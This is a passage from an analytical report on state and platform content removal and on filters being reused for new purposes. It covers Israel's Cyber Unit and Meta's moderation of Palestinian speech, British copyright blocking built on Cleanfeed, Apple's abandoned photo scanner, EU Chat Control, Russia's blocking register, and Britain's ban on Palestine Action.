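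Israel defends the unit partly on practical grounds. Its security agencies believe that online incitement influenced the wave of stabbings that began in October 2015. Many people who post such material are anonymous or live abroad, where Israeli prosecutors cannot reach them. The unit also knows the platforms' rules better than an ordinary victim of threats. According to the legal website Lawfare, the state argued in court that without voluntary referrals "a situation of total anarchy would emerge".

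### The 2021 judgment

Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, to stop the referrals. They argued that the state was restricting speech without a statute, a judge or a hearing for the speaker. The state replied that it was only reporting posts, as anyone can, and that the platforms made the decisions.

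The court dismissed the petition on 12 April 2021 but did not accept the state's main argument. Deputy President Hanan Melcer held that a referral is a governmental act, because the state deals with the platforms repeatedly and can regulate them if they refuse too often. He quoted the unit's head, Haim Vismonski, who had written that companies cooperate more because they fear new laws, and that this "somewhat undermines the voluntary basis".

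A governmental act needs legal authority, and Melcer found it for the referrals in the government's residual power to act where the law has not given a task to anyone else. The government cannot use that power to infringe a basic right, so the case depended on whether the referrals infringed freedom of expression. Melcer decided that the petitioners had not shown that they did. The platforms made the final decision, and there was no evidence that they lacked independent judgement. Some of the accounts might have been bots, which have no rights. The petitioners had also chosen not to make the platforms parties to the case, so the court could not ask the platforms how they decided. Justice Alex Stein agreed with Melcer. President Esther Hayut would have dismissed the petition because of these gaps, without ruling on the unit's authority.

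The petitioners could have brought in the platforms, and not doing so hurt their case. But the court also criticised the unit for not documenting the content it asked platforms to remove, and users did not learn that the state was involved. The petitioners therefore had to prove harm with evidence that almost nobody outside the unit and the platforms could have collected. Shadmy and Shany (2021) call the decision "significant yet deeply flawed", and Adalah called it a blank check in *Israeli Supreme Court green lights Israel's 'Cyber Unit'*.

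Melcer did caution that the unit stayed within the law "at times just barely". He made non-binding recommendations that the unit publish its procedure and give more detail in its reports, and that the authorities consider legislation and some form of oversight after the fact.

### How a designation becomes a removal

Meta keeps a private list of dangerous organisations and individuals. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, the list includes at least everyone on three American government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Listed groups cannot have accounts. Until December 2023, other users could not "praise" them, which included speaking positively about a group or presenting its cause as legitimate. Meta then replaced the ban on "praise" with a ban on "glorification" of a group's violence or hate, but it also banned "unclear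 references".

Meta lets users report on a listed group, discuss it neutrally or condemn it, but removes a post if the user's intention is unclear. The user also receives a severe strike, which can block them from livestreaming for 30 days and stop Meta from recommending their account to new people. Someone outside the United States can therefore lose much of their audience over an ambiguous sentence about a group the US government has designated.

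This matters more in Gaza than in most places because Hamas is on the list and also ran the government. Human Rights Watch says Instagram removed a repost from a Turkish broadcaster that quoted Gaza's health ministry as saying Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate before bombing it. Human Rights Watch presumes that the ministry's connection to Hamas triggered the removal.

Meta bases the policy partly on American laws against material support for terrorist groups. Human Rights Watch replies that, as far as is publicly known, those laws do not bar listed groups from using free social media. Banning what other people say about a group also goes further than banning the group's own accounts. The consultancy BSR recommended that Meta fund public research into what the law requires. Lawfare reported that Meta declined, saying it would rely on its own lawyers.

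A mistake in May 2021 shows how easily efforts to block a designated group can also block unrelated speech. An employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Instagram users were posting with that hashtag about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier. The block hid their posts from search results. Adding the hashtag took almost no work, and there is no sign that any government asked for the block.

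### BSR's review of May 2021

The #AlAqsa block happened during protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem, which led to Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes. The Oversight Board later recommended an independent review of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta commissioned BSR to do it. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, examined individual removals, analysed Meta's internal data and published its findings in September 2022.

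BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating posts in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed this largely to terrorist designations and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis, so more hostile speech in Hebrew stayed up.

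The Arabic classifier probably worked less well on the Palestinian dialect. It learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood the dialect, so it likely reproduced their mistakes. The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta did not have enough Arabic or Hebrew reviewers. Wrongful strikes stayed on the accounts of users who did not appeal.

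BSR found no evidence of intentional bias. It found errors in both directions, including wrongful penalties for Israeli users and incitement against Israelis that Meta missed. Nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules, so a higher removal rate in Arabic does not prove bias. The individual posts that Meta removed by mistake are better evidence. BSR did not consider its data good enough to publish in detail, so outsiders cannot check the size of the difference.

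Meta has since launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. In November 2024, more than a year after the war in Gaza began, it started sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. That total includes four things Meta says it was doing before the review, and Meta's definition of "complete" includes recommendations it had promised to carry out only in part. Meta dropped plans to explain strikes more precisely in the remaining policy areas and to track hate speech according to the group targeted.

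### Human Rights Watch's cases

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked social media users to send evidence of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. It posted the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Researchers checked screenshots, context and any notices from Meta. They excluded cases they could not verify and posts that might incite violence or hatred. The remaining 1,050 cases came from more than 60 countries, and all but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians.

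The ratio of 1,049 to one is weak evidence of how Meta treated each side, because people chose whether to respond and followers of Human Rights Watch are not a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that its cases may not reflect the overall pattern, and that Meta allowed a great deal of pro-Palestinian speech. The study is much better evidence that wrongful removals happened in many countries and followed recurring patterns.

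Instagram and Facebook removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam, the reason Meta gave most often in these cases. They removed pictures of dead Palestinians who were fully clothed under the rule against nudity. In hundreds of cases, they applied the dangerous organisations policy to neutral mentions of Hamas. More than 300 users showed that they could not appeal.

Part of the explanation is probably that, after the attack, Meta changed the confidence threshold at which its systems acted automatically, as it told United Nations experts in a letter (Meta, 2024). Human Rights Watch reports that Meta lowered the threshold, which catches more harmful posts but also more harmless ones. Meta justified the change by the need to protect lives during a crisis. It acknowledged that such measures could limit "harmless or even helpful content" and said that it kept them temporary. It had also relaxed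 some anti-spam limits and removed some graphic posts without imposing strikes. To show that it was even-handed, it pointed out that it had disabled the accounts of Tzav 9, an Israeli group that organised blockades of aid trucks.

### "Shaheed"

Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The word is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents, disasters or wars, and it is a common name. Under its dangerous organisations policy, Meta removed any post it found that applied the word to someone on the policy's list, even in a news report.

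Meta had started to reconsider this rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. In its March 2024 opinion, the Board called the ban disproportionate. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. The Board said news reports and neutral discussion should stay up even then.

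CyberWell, in *Shaheed* (2024), warned that the change could spread material that promotes terrorism. Meta tested the proposal on real posts from several markets and concluded, in its *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), that the Board's three signs caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much other speech. It accepted the new rule that July, Fortune reported in *Meta reverses policy on a controversial Arabic term* (2024). Meta therefore narrowed a removal rule during a war, although it did so four years after recognising the problem. Because Meta has designated the 7 October attack, posts that mention it may still be removed if a moderator fails to recognise them as news or discussion.

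Meta refused to publish the number of names on its list or the accuracy of its classifiers in each language. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how many wrongful removals the new rule has prevented. The digital rights organisation SMEX criticised Meta's response for being vague and keeping the list secret.

### The leaked requests

Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* (April 2025) gave the most detailed account of Israel's requests, using internal Meta data that whistleblowers supplied and other sources at the company confirmed. According to the data, Meta had granted 94% of Israel's requests since 7 October 2023 and removed more than 90,000 posts, taking 30 seconds on average. About 95% of the requests fell under Meta's categories for terrorism or for violence and incitement. More than half targeted users in Egypt, Jordan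 and the Palestinian territories, and only 1.3% targeted users in Israel. By contrast, 95% of Brazil's requests concerned Brazilian content.

Every Israeli request after the attack used the same text. It described the attack and said the attached links contained incitement and, in some cases, humiliating images of people the attackers had killed, injured or kidnapped. Victims' families have an obvious interest in getting such images removed quickly. But the requests covered an average of about 15 posts each and did not explain what was wrong with any particular post. The Cyber Unit may have assessed each post separately, as its procedure requires, but it did not give Meta its reasons.

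Meta (2025) replied in June that it strongly disagreed with the allegations, especially those of bias among its staff. It said it first checks whether reported content breaks its policies and, if it doesn't, carries out a legal review and then a human rights review. An average of 30 seconds leaves little time for more than the first check. Drop Site's sources say Meta removed posts without any human review after Israel reported them.

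According to the leak, Meta's expanded automated systems had also removed or suppressed an estimated 38.8 million additional posts since late 2023. Drop Site presents this as part of Israel's campaign, and a connection is plausible. Meta says it uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers and to improve the lists of banned material that its matching systems use. Removing a post at Israel's request could therefore lead Meta's systems to remove copies and similar posts, as happened with the drill track in London.

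But nothing published shows how many of the 38.8 million removals began that way. That total is more than 400 times the number of posts Meta removed directly at Israel's request. Meta had also changed its automatic thresholds, and the war had produced many new posts, many of which broke the rules. The automated total therefore can't be treated as a count of lawful posts or of Israeli requests.

### Telling the explanations apart

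Poor language tools explain much of what BSR found in 2021, but most of the posts Human Rights Watch collected were in English. Human Rights Watch's audience may include more English speakers, so its sample could be missing many wrongful removals in Arabic. Even so, a moderator's misunderstanding of Palestinian Arabic does not explain why Meta removed "Ceasefire Now" as spam, and some of the failures were in automated systems that had nothing to do with language.

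The evidence for an overly broad rule is stronger. Under its ban on "shaheed", Meta removed lawful posts whether or not a government had complained, and it acknowledged doing so. A better Arabic classifier would have enforced that ban more thoroughly. BSR also pointed out that official terrorist lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups, the same problem it had found in GIFCT's database. A company can therefore apply the same policy to everyone and still restrict Palestinians more than Israelis.

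The state certainly targeted particular posts, since the unit's job is to choose them. It is harder to say how many of those posts were lawful, because no independent reviewer has examined a sample of the requests. The answer also depends on which country's law applies, since a post can be a crime in Israel but legal where it was written.

The broad rule also makes it easier for states to target posts. The unit is allowed to refer only posts that break the platform's terms, so a wider rule gives it more to report and gives Meta a reason to agree. Meta granted 94% of the requests. If it did so because its rules already banned nearly everything Israel reported, and not out of deference, the rate should have fallen for posts containing "shaheed" after Meta relaxed its rule on the word in 2024. Meta could check this from its own records. In August 2021 it promised to publish figures on government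 requests made under its rules, but in December 2025 it was still developing a way to count the resulting removals and gave no publication date.

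## Filters for child abuse images: extended in Britain, abandoned by Apple

Two cases about child abuse images are useful comparisons with the extremist ones because the people involved argued openly about reusing a filter and left a written record. In 2011 film studios persuaded an English judge to extend a filter for child abuse pages to a piracy site, and he explained how the filter's cost affected his decision. In 2021 Apple designed a scanner for child abuse photos. Critics warned that governments would find other uses for it, and Apple never switched it on.

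### PhotoDNA and the British blocklist

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and Facebook adopted it two years later. It compares images with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. The hashes come from bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. Abelson and colleagues explain that these bodies may legally keep images that a company must report and destroy. GIFCT's founders later used the same model for terrorist content.

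The IWF also keeps a list of web pages that contain child abuse images. It updates the list twice a day and sends it in encrypted form to internet providers, which block the pages. BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, launched its blocking system, Cleanfeed, in 2004. BT paid a six-figure sum for the system and about as much again for later upgrades, according to the High Court judge Richard Arnold in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014). Cleanfeed first diverts traffic bound for any server that hosts a listed page. A second machine then blocks only the listed pages.

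On 5 December 2008 the IWF added a Wikipedia article to its blocklist. The article was about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 Scorpions album whose cover showed a naked ten-year-old girl. Most British internet users lost access to the article's text, although they could still open the picture at its own address. The filters also sent everyone's Wikipedia traffic through a few machines, so Wikipedia could no longer tell British users apart and blocked anonymous edits from six providers that served about 95% of the country's home users. The IWF removed the page from its list four days later, citing how long the picture had existed and how widely available it was.

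The IWF had made a poor decision about a borderline picture, which it still considered potentially illegal. That is a different problem from censorship creep. But Wikipedia's editors noticed the block at once and had the attention of the press, whereas the owner of an obscure website might have seen only a fall in British visitors.

The IWF has since narrowed its remit. It stopped handling material inciting racial hatred in 2011 and obscene material involving adults in 2017. Cleanfeed expanded without any change to the IWF's list.

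### The order against BT

Newzbin2 helped people find and download pirated films. The High Court had ruled against its nearly identical predecessor in 2010, but Newzbin2 soon opened at the same web address, run by unknown people apparently abroad. Six Hollywood studios then asked the court to make BT block it. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) describes this as a test case, which the studios planned to follow with applications against the other large providers. Under the studios' draft order, BT could comply by using Cleanfeed.

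BT opposed the application. According to Silicon UK, it told the court that an order would be the "thin end of the wedge" and lead to hundreds more. It also argued that the order would amount to general monitoring of its customers and breach the right to freedom of expression. IRIS Merlin reports that Arnold rejected these arguments. He ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011.

BT's earlier success counted against it. According to a case summary, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it. This is the summariser's wording rather than the judge's, but a company invites much the same argument when it advertises what its filter can do.

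Arnold considered cost again that October, when he settled the details. BT estimated that it would spend about £5,000 on the initial block and £100 each time the studios reported a new address for the site. Arnold called the cost "modest and proportionate" and made BT pay it, on the grounds that BT profited from the service its customers were using to infringe copyright. MarkJ (2011) reports in *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy* that Newzbin2's operators had already released software to get round the block.

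Both sides accepted that BT's customers could evade the block, and Arnold said that the order would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of them. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist who had studied Cleanfeed, criticised this on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. He suggested that if BT used Cleanfeed alone, a customer might get past the block by adding an "s" to the "http" in the address.

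An imperfect block may be worth £5,000 to protect a film studio's income, but it would be much harder to justify if BT had to build a filter from nothing. The case therefore illustrates the cost-lowering argument. SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) records that the final order also followed the existing system's coverage, applying to customers whose service already had Cleanfeed.

Protecting film studios plainly falls outside the filter's original purpose of protecting children, so the extension fails the first test for creep. It does much better on openness. BT's lawyers argued against it in public, the judge published his reasons, and one person who said he was a BT customer made written submissions, although the judge gave them limited weight. Parliament's copyright act had also allowed such injunctions since 2003, a year before Cleanfeed existed, though the filter made them cheap to carry out.

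### What British courts blocked next

The other providers did not oppose later applications, and Arnold decided most of them without a hearing. In his 2014 judgment, he listed the orders made up to that October and granted a new kind of order.

| Applicants | Websites | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Film studios | 15 | Newzbin2, EZTV, SolarMovie |
| Record companies | 25 | The Pirate Bay, 1337X |
| Football's Premier League | 1 | FirstRow |
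| Owners of luxury brands | 6 | Sellers of counterfeit Cartier, Montblanc and IWC goods |

Blocking expanded as BT had predicted, but more slowly. There were 41 copyright blocks in three years, and applications were pending against another 36 sites. An unopposed application cost a film studio about £14,000 per site, plus £3,600 a year for monitoring and updates, which gave the studios a reason to concentrate on the worst offenders.

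No statute provided for the trade mark blocking orders that the luxury brands wanted, but Arnold found the authority in the court's general power to grant injunctions where it is "just and convenient". He was uneasy about how far such orders might extend. One group of brands had identified about 239,000 websites that might be infringing its trade marks, and nobody had properly explained why it had picked these six.

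Arnold granted the orders anyway, "after some hesitation", relying on the cost and success of earlier blocking. The providers already had the technology and had paid for much of it to block child abuse pages or offer parental controls. An expert hired by the brands had compared traffic to major pirate streaming sites in Britain and elsewhere. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 71% in Britain and rose by 28% in the rest of the world. Many British users had moved to other pirate sites, but their total use of such sites grew by only 11%, compared with 51% elsewhere. Arnold concluded that blocking had been reasonably effective against piracy and would probably work at least as well against counterfeits.

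In the cases involving extremist content, the evidence that success leads to expansion is mostly politicians' speeches. This judgment is stronger evidence, because a court used measurements of one set of blocks as a reason to order blocks on a different subject.

But Cleanfeed's role was already shrinking. Sky had filtered child abuse pages since 2006, but in 2011 it spent a six-figure sum on a new system just for copyright orders. In 2012 BT spent a seven-figure sum on a second system, which it used for both court orders and parental controls. TalkTalk used its child abuse filter only for child abuse pages. The order had seemed cheap because the equipment already existed, but providers then bought new equipment, which made later orders look cheap.

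The estimate of £100 per update also looks too low. By 2014 each update took BT about 14 hours of staff time, including an hour of a lawyer's time. Providers had also blocked sites by mistake. In August 2013 an apparently faulty notice from the Premier League led BT and Virgin to block the website of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for four days. That December Sky blocked the picture-sharing site Imgur. The providers depended on the rights-holders to identify the right addresses, so the companies that wanted the blocks also curated the list.

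Arnold let affected customers ask the court to change or end a block, and required the page they saw to name whoever had obtained it. Each order would also expire, he provisionally suggested after two years, unless the providers agreed to renew it or the court renewed it. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports that the Supreme Court changed who paid in 2018, requiring the brands to reimburse the providers for the cost of implementing the blocks. An applicant who pays that cost has less reason to ask for a block of little value.

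Under government pressure, the four largest internet providers agreed in 2013 to offer family filters to all new customers. That October, the government said it was considering using technology similar to the child abuse filter to block extremist material.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple announced its scanner in August 2021 and planned to release it in the United States that autumn. Most companies scan files on their own servers. Apple wanted to do part of the matching on the user's phone, before the phone uploaded a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Users could have avoided the scan by not storing their photos there.

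The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo and compare it with a list of hashes of known child abuse images. It would upload the result in a form that Apple could not read until the account had enough matches. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) gives the initial threshold as 30 matches (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Apple would then run a different hash on its own servers to help catch harmless pictures that somebody had doctored to produce a match. An employee would look at the pictures only after this second check, and would then decide whether to report the user.

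To address the fear that a government would add other pictures to the list, Apple planned to include only hashes supplied by at least two child protection organisations in countries with different governments. Eric Rescorla, then at the software organisation Mozilla, explained this rule on his blog Educated Guesswork. Apple also promised to refuse any government's demand to add other material.

These precautions would have made it difficult to add an image to the list secretly. A government that added a cartoon of its president would have needed a second organisation abroad to add it too. Even then, a user with only that cartoon would have been far below the threshold, and an Apple employee reviewing the picture would have seen that it had nothing to do with child abuse.

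Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security experts, were more worried about open demands. They wrote that once the software was on every phone, "only policy decisions" would prevent its use on other material of interest to governments, and a software update could extend it beyond still images. They pointed out that Britain, Australia and the European Union already had laws that could force a company to retarget its scanning. EU discussions of scanning covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Even NCMEC might want wider scanning, since its mission includes finding missing children and the scanner could be adapted to recognise faces.

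They also predicted that courts might order scanning for intimate pictures shared without consent, and that copyright owners would then sue to have their own material blocked. The second prediction has a precedent in Cleanfeed, the filter that BT refused to use for the studios until a judge overruled it. Apple's promise was sincere as far as anyone knows, but a company is unlikely to keep a promise to disobey a valid court order unless it is prepared to leave the country or withdraw the product.

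More than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple to abandon the plan, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a letter to a child safety group in August 2023, Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways to attack. He also accepted the critics' argument that searching for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance and create a demand to search other types.

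### Why only Cleanfeed spread

The most important difference is probably legal power. A statute allowed the High Court to give BT an order. American companies must report child abuse images that they find, but nobody had ordered Apple to look for them on its customers' phones, so it could cancel its scanning plan.

Apple's critics also had the advantage of objecting early. They began within days of the announcement, before any customer had the scanner. BT made its "thin end of the wedge" argument seven years after launching Cleanfeed, when the filter was familiar and its cost was known. Engineers and campaigners who want to prevent a tool's reuse are in a much stronger position while the operator can still decide not to build it.

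It also mattered that BT already had a working system, because the studios could name it in their draft order and BT could say what it would cost to use. Apple had published a design, so it would be awkward for the company to claim that such scanning was impossible, but a court would still have had to make it finish the software and install it on people's phones.

All three differences would have pushed the outcomes in the same direction, so two cases can't show how much each contributed. Sky already had a filter but built a new system for copyright orders, which suggests that legal power can matter more than spare capacity. Capacity may have mattered most in the first court case, when the judge was still deciding whether blocking was reasonable to ask. Apple also had a commercial reason to listen, because it sells its phones partly on privacy.

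### The European dispute over private messages

Demand for scanning continued after Apple's retreat. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. It would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. To scan encrypted messages, a company would have had to do so on the user's device or weaken the encryption. The Commission therefore wanted to require something close to what Apple had just declined to do voluntarily.

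The proposal has since narrowed. In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that scanning orders should be temporary, a last resort and approved by a judicial authority. In November 2025 the Council, representing the governments, adopted a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, quotes critics who saw the replacement as indirect pressure, because it would reward or penalise companies according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

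The remaining dispute is over voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages. Companies do this under a temporary law that now runs until 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Meister describes the choice as letting companies scan all their users or requiring them to scan suspects (*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, 2026).

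According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which adults approach children for sex. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and particular users, with prior approval, which Rudl (2026) describes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* as a judge's permission.

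All of this concerns child abuse, so none of it is creep by the first test. But each step needs a different tool. Hash matching finds known images, a classifier finds new ones, and detecting grooming requires analysing what people write to each other. Since hash matching cannot target a whole subject, the limit to known images would do more to prevent reuse than its modest wording suggests.

Supporters of scanning have cited both failure and success. Spain's representative said that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The IWF has argued that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. That argument supports a permanent law, but not the extension to grooming. The proposal has not expanded to terrorism or copyright in four years of negotiation, despite the EU's earlier interest in scanning for terrorist material.

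The sixth round of talks, in late September 2026, ended without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. The Irish presidency of the Council, which had described Parliament's negotiators as "hardline", then planned to involve the leaders of Parliament's political groups. The campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, and further talks were scheduled for 8 December. If those talks fail, companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary law until 3 April 2028.

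## When the legal meaning of extremism widens: Russia and Britain

A parliament or a court can widen the removal of content by changing the law, without the new tools needed for the wider searches of private messages proposed in Europe. Platforms and internet providers already have lists of banned groups and systems for acting on them, so when a state adds a group, posts that were lawful the day before become subject to removal. Russia has added groups repeatedly, through courts that very rarely refuse. Britain added the direct-action group Palestine Action in July 2025, when it banned the group as a terrorist organisation, and British judges have disagreed about that decision since.

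### Russia's blocking register

In July 2012 Russia passed Federal Law 139-FZ, which created a national register of banned web pages. Its supporters presented it as child protection. From that November officials could list three kinds of material without going to court: child abuse images, information about making or buying drugs, and information about suicide methods. They could also list anything a court had banned, which already included extremist material. If neither the site's owner nor the hosting company removed a listed page, internet providers had to block it.

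The register soon led internet providers to block unrelated sites. In December 2012 they blocked Vladimir Kharitonov's website about electronic publishing because it shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed stories. The European Court of Human Rights did not rule in his favour until June 2020, in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia*.

A second law, in force from February 2014, took the courts out of extremism cases. The Prosecutor General or a deputy could now order the immediate blocking of any site that contained calls for riots, extremist activity or unauthorised demonstrations. On 13 March, three days before the disputed referendum in Crimea, providers blocked three opposition news sites (Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and EJ.ru) and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The European Court held in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020) that blocking the news sites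 had violated freedom of expression, but that ruling, six years after the blocking, also came too late to have much effect.

A call to join a peaceful march has nothing to do with protecting children, so this extension fails the first test for creep. The register probably made the extension easier to enforce, because providers had already spent 15 months blocking addresses supplied by Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, and the prosecutors' orders went through the same regulator.

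But the wish to control protest predated the register. Parliament created the register after a winter of large demonstrations over election fraud, in the same summer that it raised the fines for unauthorised protests and introduced the "foreign agent" label for organisations funded from abroad. Some supporters of the register sincerely wanted to protect children. People who wanted political blocking also had a reason to support it, as in Volokh's arithmetic, but this doesn't prove that anyone who voted for the register was already planning political blocking.

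### Who counts as an extremist in Russia

Russia's 2002 law on extremist activity defines extremism very loosely. It covers stirring up social, racial, national or religious discord, even if nobody uses or urges violence. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticised this breadth in 2012.

On 9 June 2021 the Moscow City Court declared Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and his network of regional offices extremist. Prosecutors accused them of trying to destabilise the country under cover of liberal slogans. The court heard the case in private because part of the file was secret. In July Roskomnadzor blocked nearly 50 websites linked to Navalny. That September Apple and Google removed his Smart Voting app, which recommended the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. Russian officials had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies'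 local staff, and because of the designation they could now argue that the app belonged to an extremist organisation.

In March 2022 another Moscow court applied the extremist label to Meta, which itself removes extremists from its platforms. Meta had temporarily allowed some users to call for violence against the Russian soldiers invading Ukraine. The court made an exception for WhatsApp.

The next designation came on 30 November 2023, when the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT public movement" at the Justice Ministry's request. No organisation of that name existed. The hearing was closed, and nobody appeared for the defence. People cannot know in advance what counts as belonging to the movement, as they could with a foundation, so police and judges decide case by case. Early in 2024 a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a woman for five days over rainbow earrings. Organising an extremist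 group carries up to ten years in prison, and taking part in one up to six.

The Supreme Court's ruling mainly added the threat of prison. The state hardly needed it to block websites, because a separate law had let officials add "propaganda" for non-traditional sexual relations to the register since December 2022. That law extended to adults a ban that parliament had introduced in 2013 to protect children.

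### Whether capacity or intent came first

Apart from the 2014 law, Russia's capacity to block content has mostly followed political intent. The clearest case is Telegram, which had refused to give the security service its encryption keys. Roskomnadzor had run a blocking register for more than five years when it tried to block the app in April 2018. It blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which broke many unrelated services but did not stop Telegram, and it gave up in June 2020.

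The state responded with a 2019 law requiring internet providers to install better traffic-filtering equipment, which Roskomnadzor controls centrally. In March 2021 the regulator used it to slow down Twitter, saying the company had left up posts about child abuse, drugs and suicide, the same three subjects that had justified the register in 2012. The filter targeted addresses containing "t.co", Twitter's short web address, so it also slowed sites such as microsoft.com and reddit.com.

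Since 1 September 2025, Russians can also be fined 3,000 to 5,000 roubles for deliberately searching for material they know to be extremist, including when they use software that hides their location. The Justice Ministry's list of such material has more than 5,000 entries. Yekaterina Mizulina, whose Safe Internet League had lobbied for the 2012 register, complained that the bill would outlaw the League's own monitoring of extremist content.

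It is much harder to say how much political speech the system blocks. An entry in the register may be one page, an entire site or an IP address that hundreds of sites share, so the number of entries is a poor measure.

### How Britain bans an organisation

Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, the home secretary may proscribe, or ban, an organisation that she believes is "concerned in terrorism". The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) sets out how this works. Terrorism means using or threatening certain kinds of action to influence the government or intimidate the public, in order to advance a political, racial or ideological cause. These actions include serious violence, but serious damage to property is enough. Both houses of Parliament must approve the ban. The organisation has no right to a hearing beforehand, but it can later apply to have the ban lifted and appeal to a specialist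 tribunal if the home secretary refuses.

Once a ban takes effect, belonging to the group or inviting support for it carries up to 14 years in prison. So does expressing an opinion that supports the group while being reckless about whether others will be encouraged to support it. Displaying an item that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months. People may still share the group's aims and say, for example, that a weapons factory should close, but praising the group may be a crime.

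The British government foresaw part of the danger when it considered widening an older power to ban organisations. It warned that it "might be exposed to pressure to target organisations" it did not regard as terrorist, according to ICLR's *Palestine Action proscription judicial review*. It called the arguments finely balanced and went ahead with the 2000 Act.

### What the Online Safety Act adds

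Until March 2025, a ban on a group did not oblige platforms to look for posts supporting it. The police could ask a platform to remove a post, and the referral unit often did. Since then, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required online services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. The Act's priority offences include terrorism offences such as inviting support for a banned group and recklessly expressing support for one.

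The company must treat a post as illegal, even without proof that the user committed a crime, if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the user's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. A moderator has perhaps a minute to decide whether somebody was reckless, a question on which a court might spend a day. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The company must also have particular regard to freedom of expression, but that duty is much vaguer, so removing too much is far less risky for the company than removing too little.

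Articles by recognised news publishers fall outside these duties. A freelance reporter's own post, or a bystander's video of an arrest, does not.

Ofcom can also require a company to use approved technology to find terrorism content in public posts. For private messages, it can do this only for child abuse material. In June 2025 it consulted on having some services match uploads against hashes of known terrorist content. When the home secretary bans another group, the change applies to every service at once without any amendment to these rules, because the duties refer to the offences and the offences refer to the list of banned groups.

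### The ban on Palestine Action

Huda Ammori and a co-founder set up Palestine Action in 2020. It mainly targeted Elbit Systems UK, part of an Israeli arms company, along with banks and other firms it believed were helping Elbit. The government counted 385 actions by the group's supporters in five years. Officials assessed three of these as terrorism, all involving serious property damage: attacks on the premises of Thales in Glasgow in 2022, Instro Precision in Kent in June 2024 and Elbit in Bristol in August 2024.

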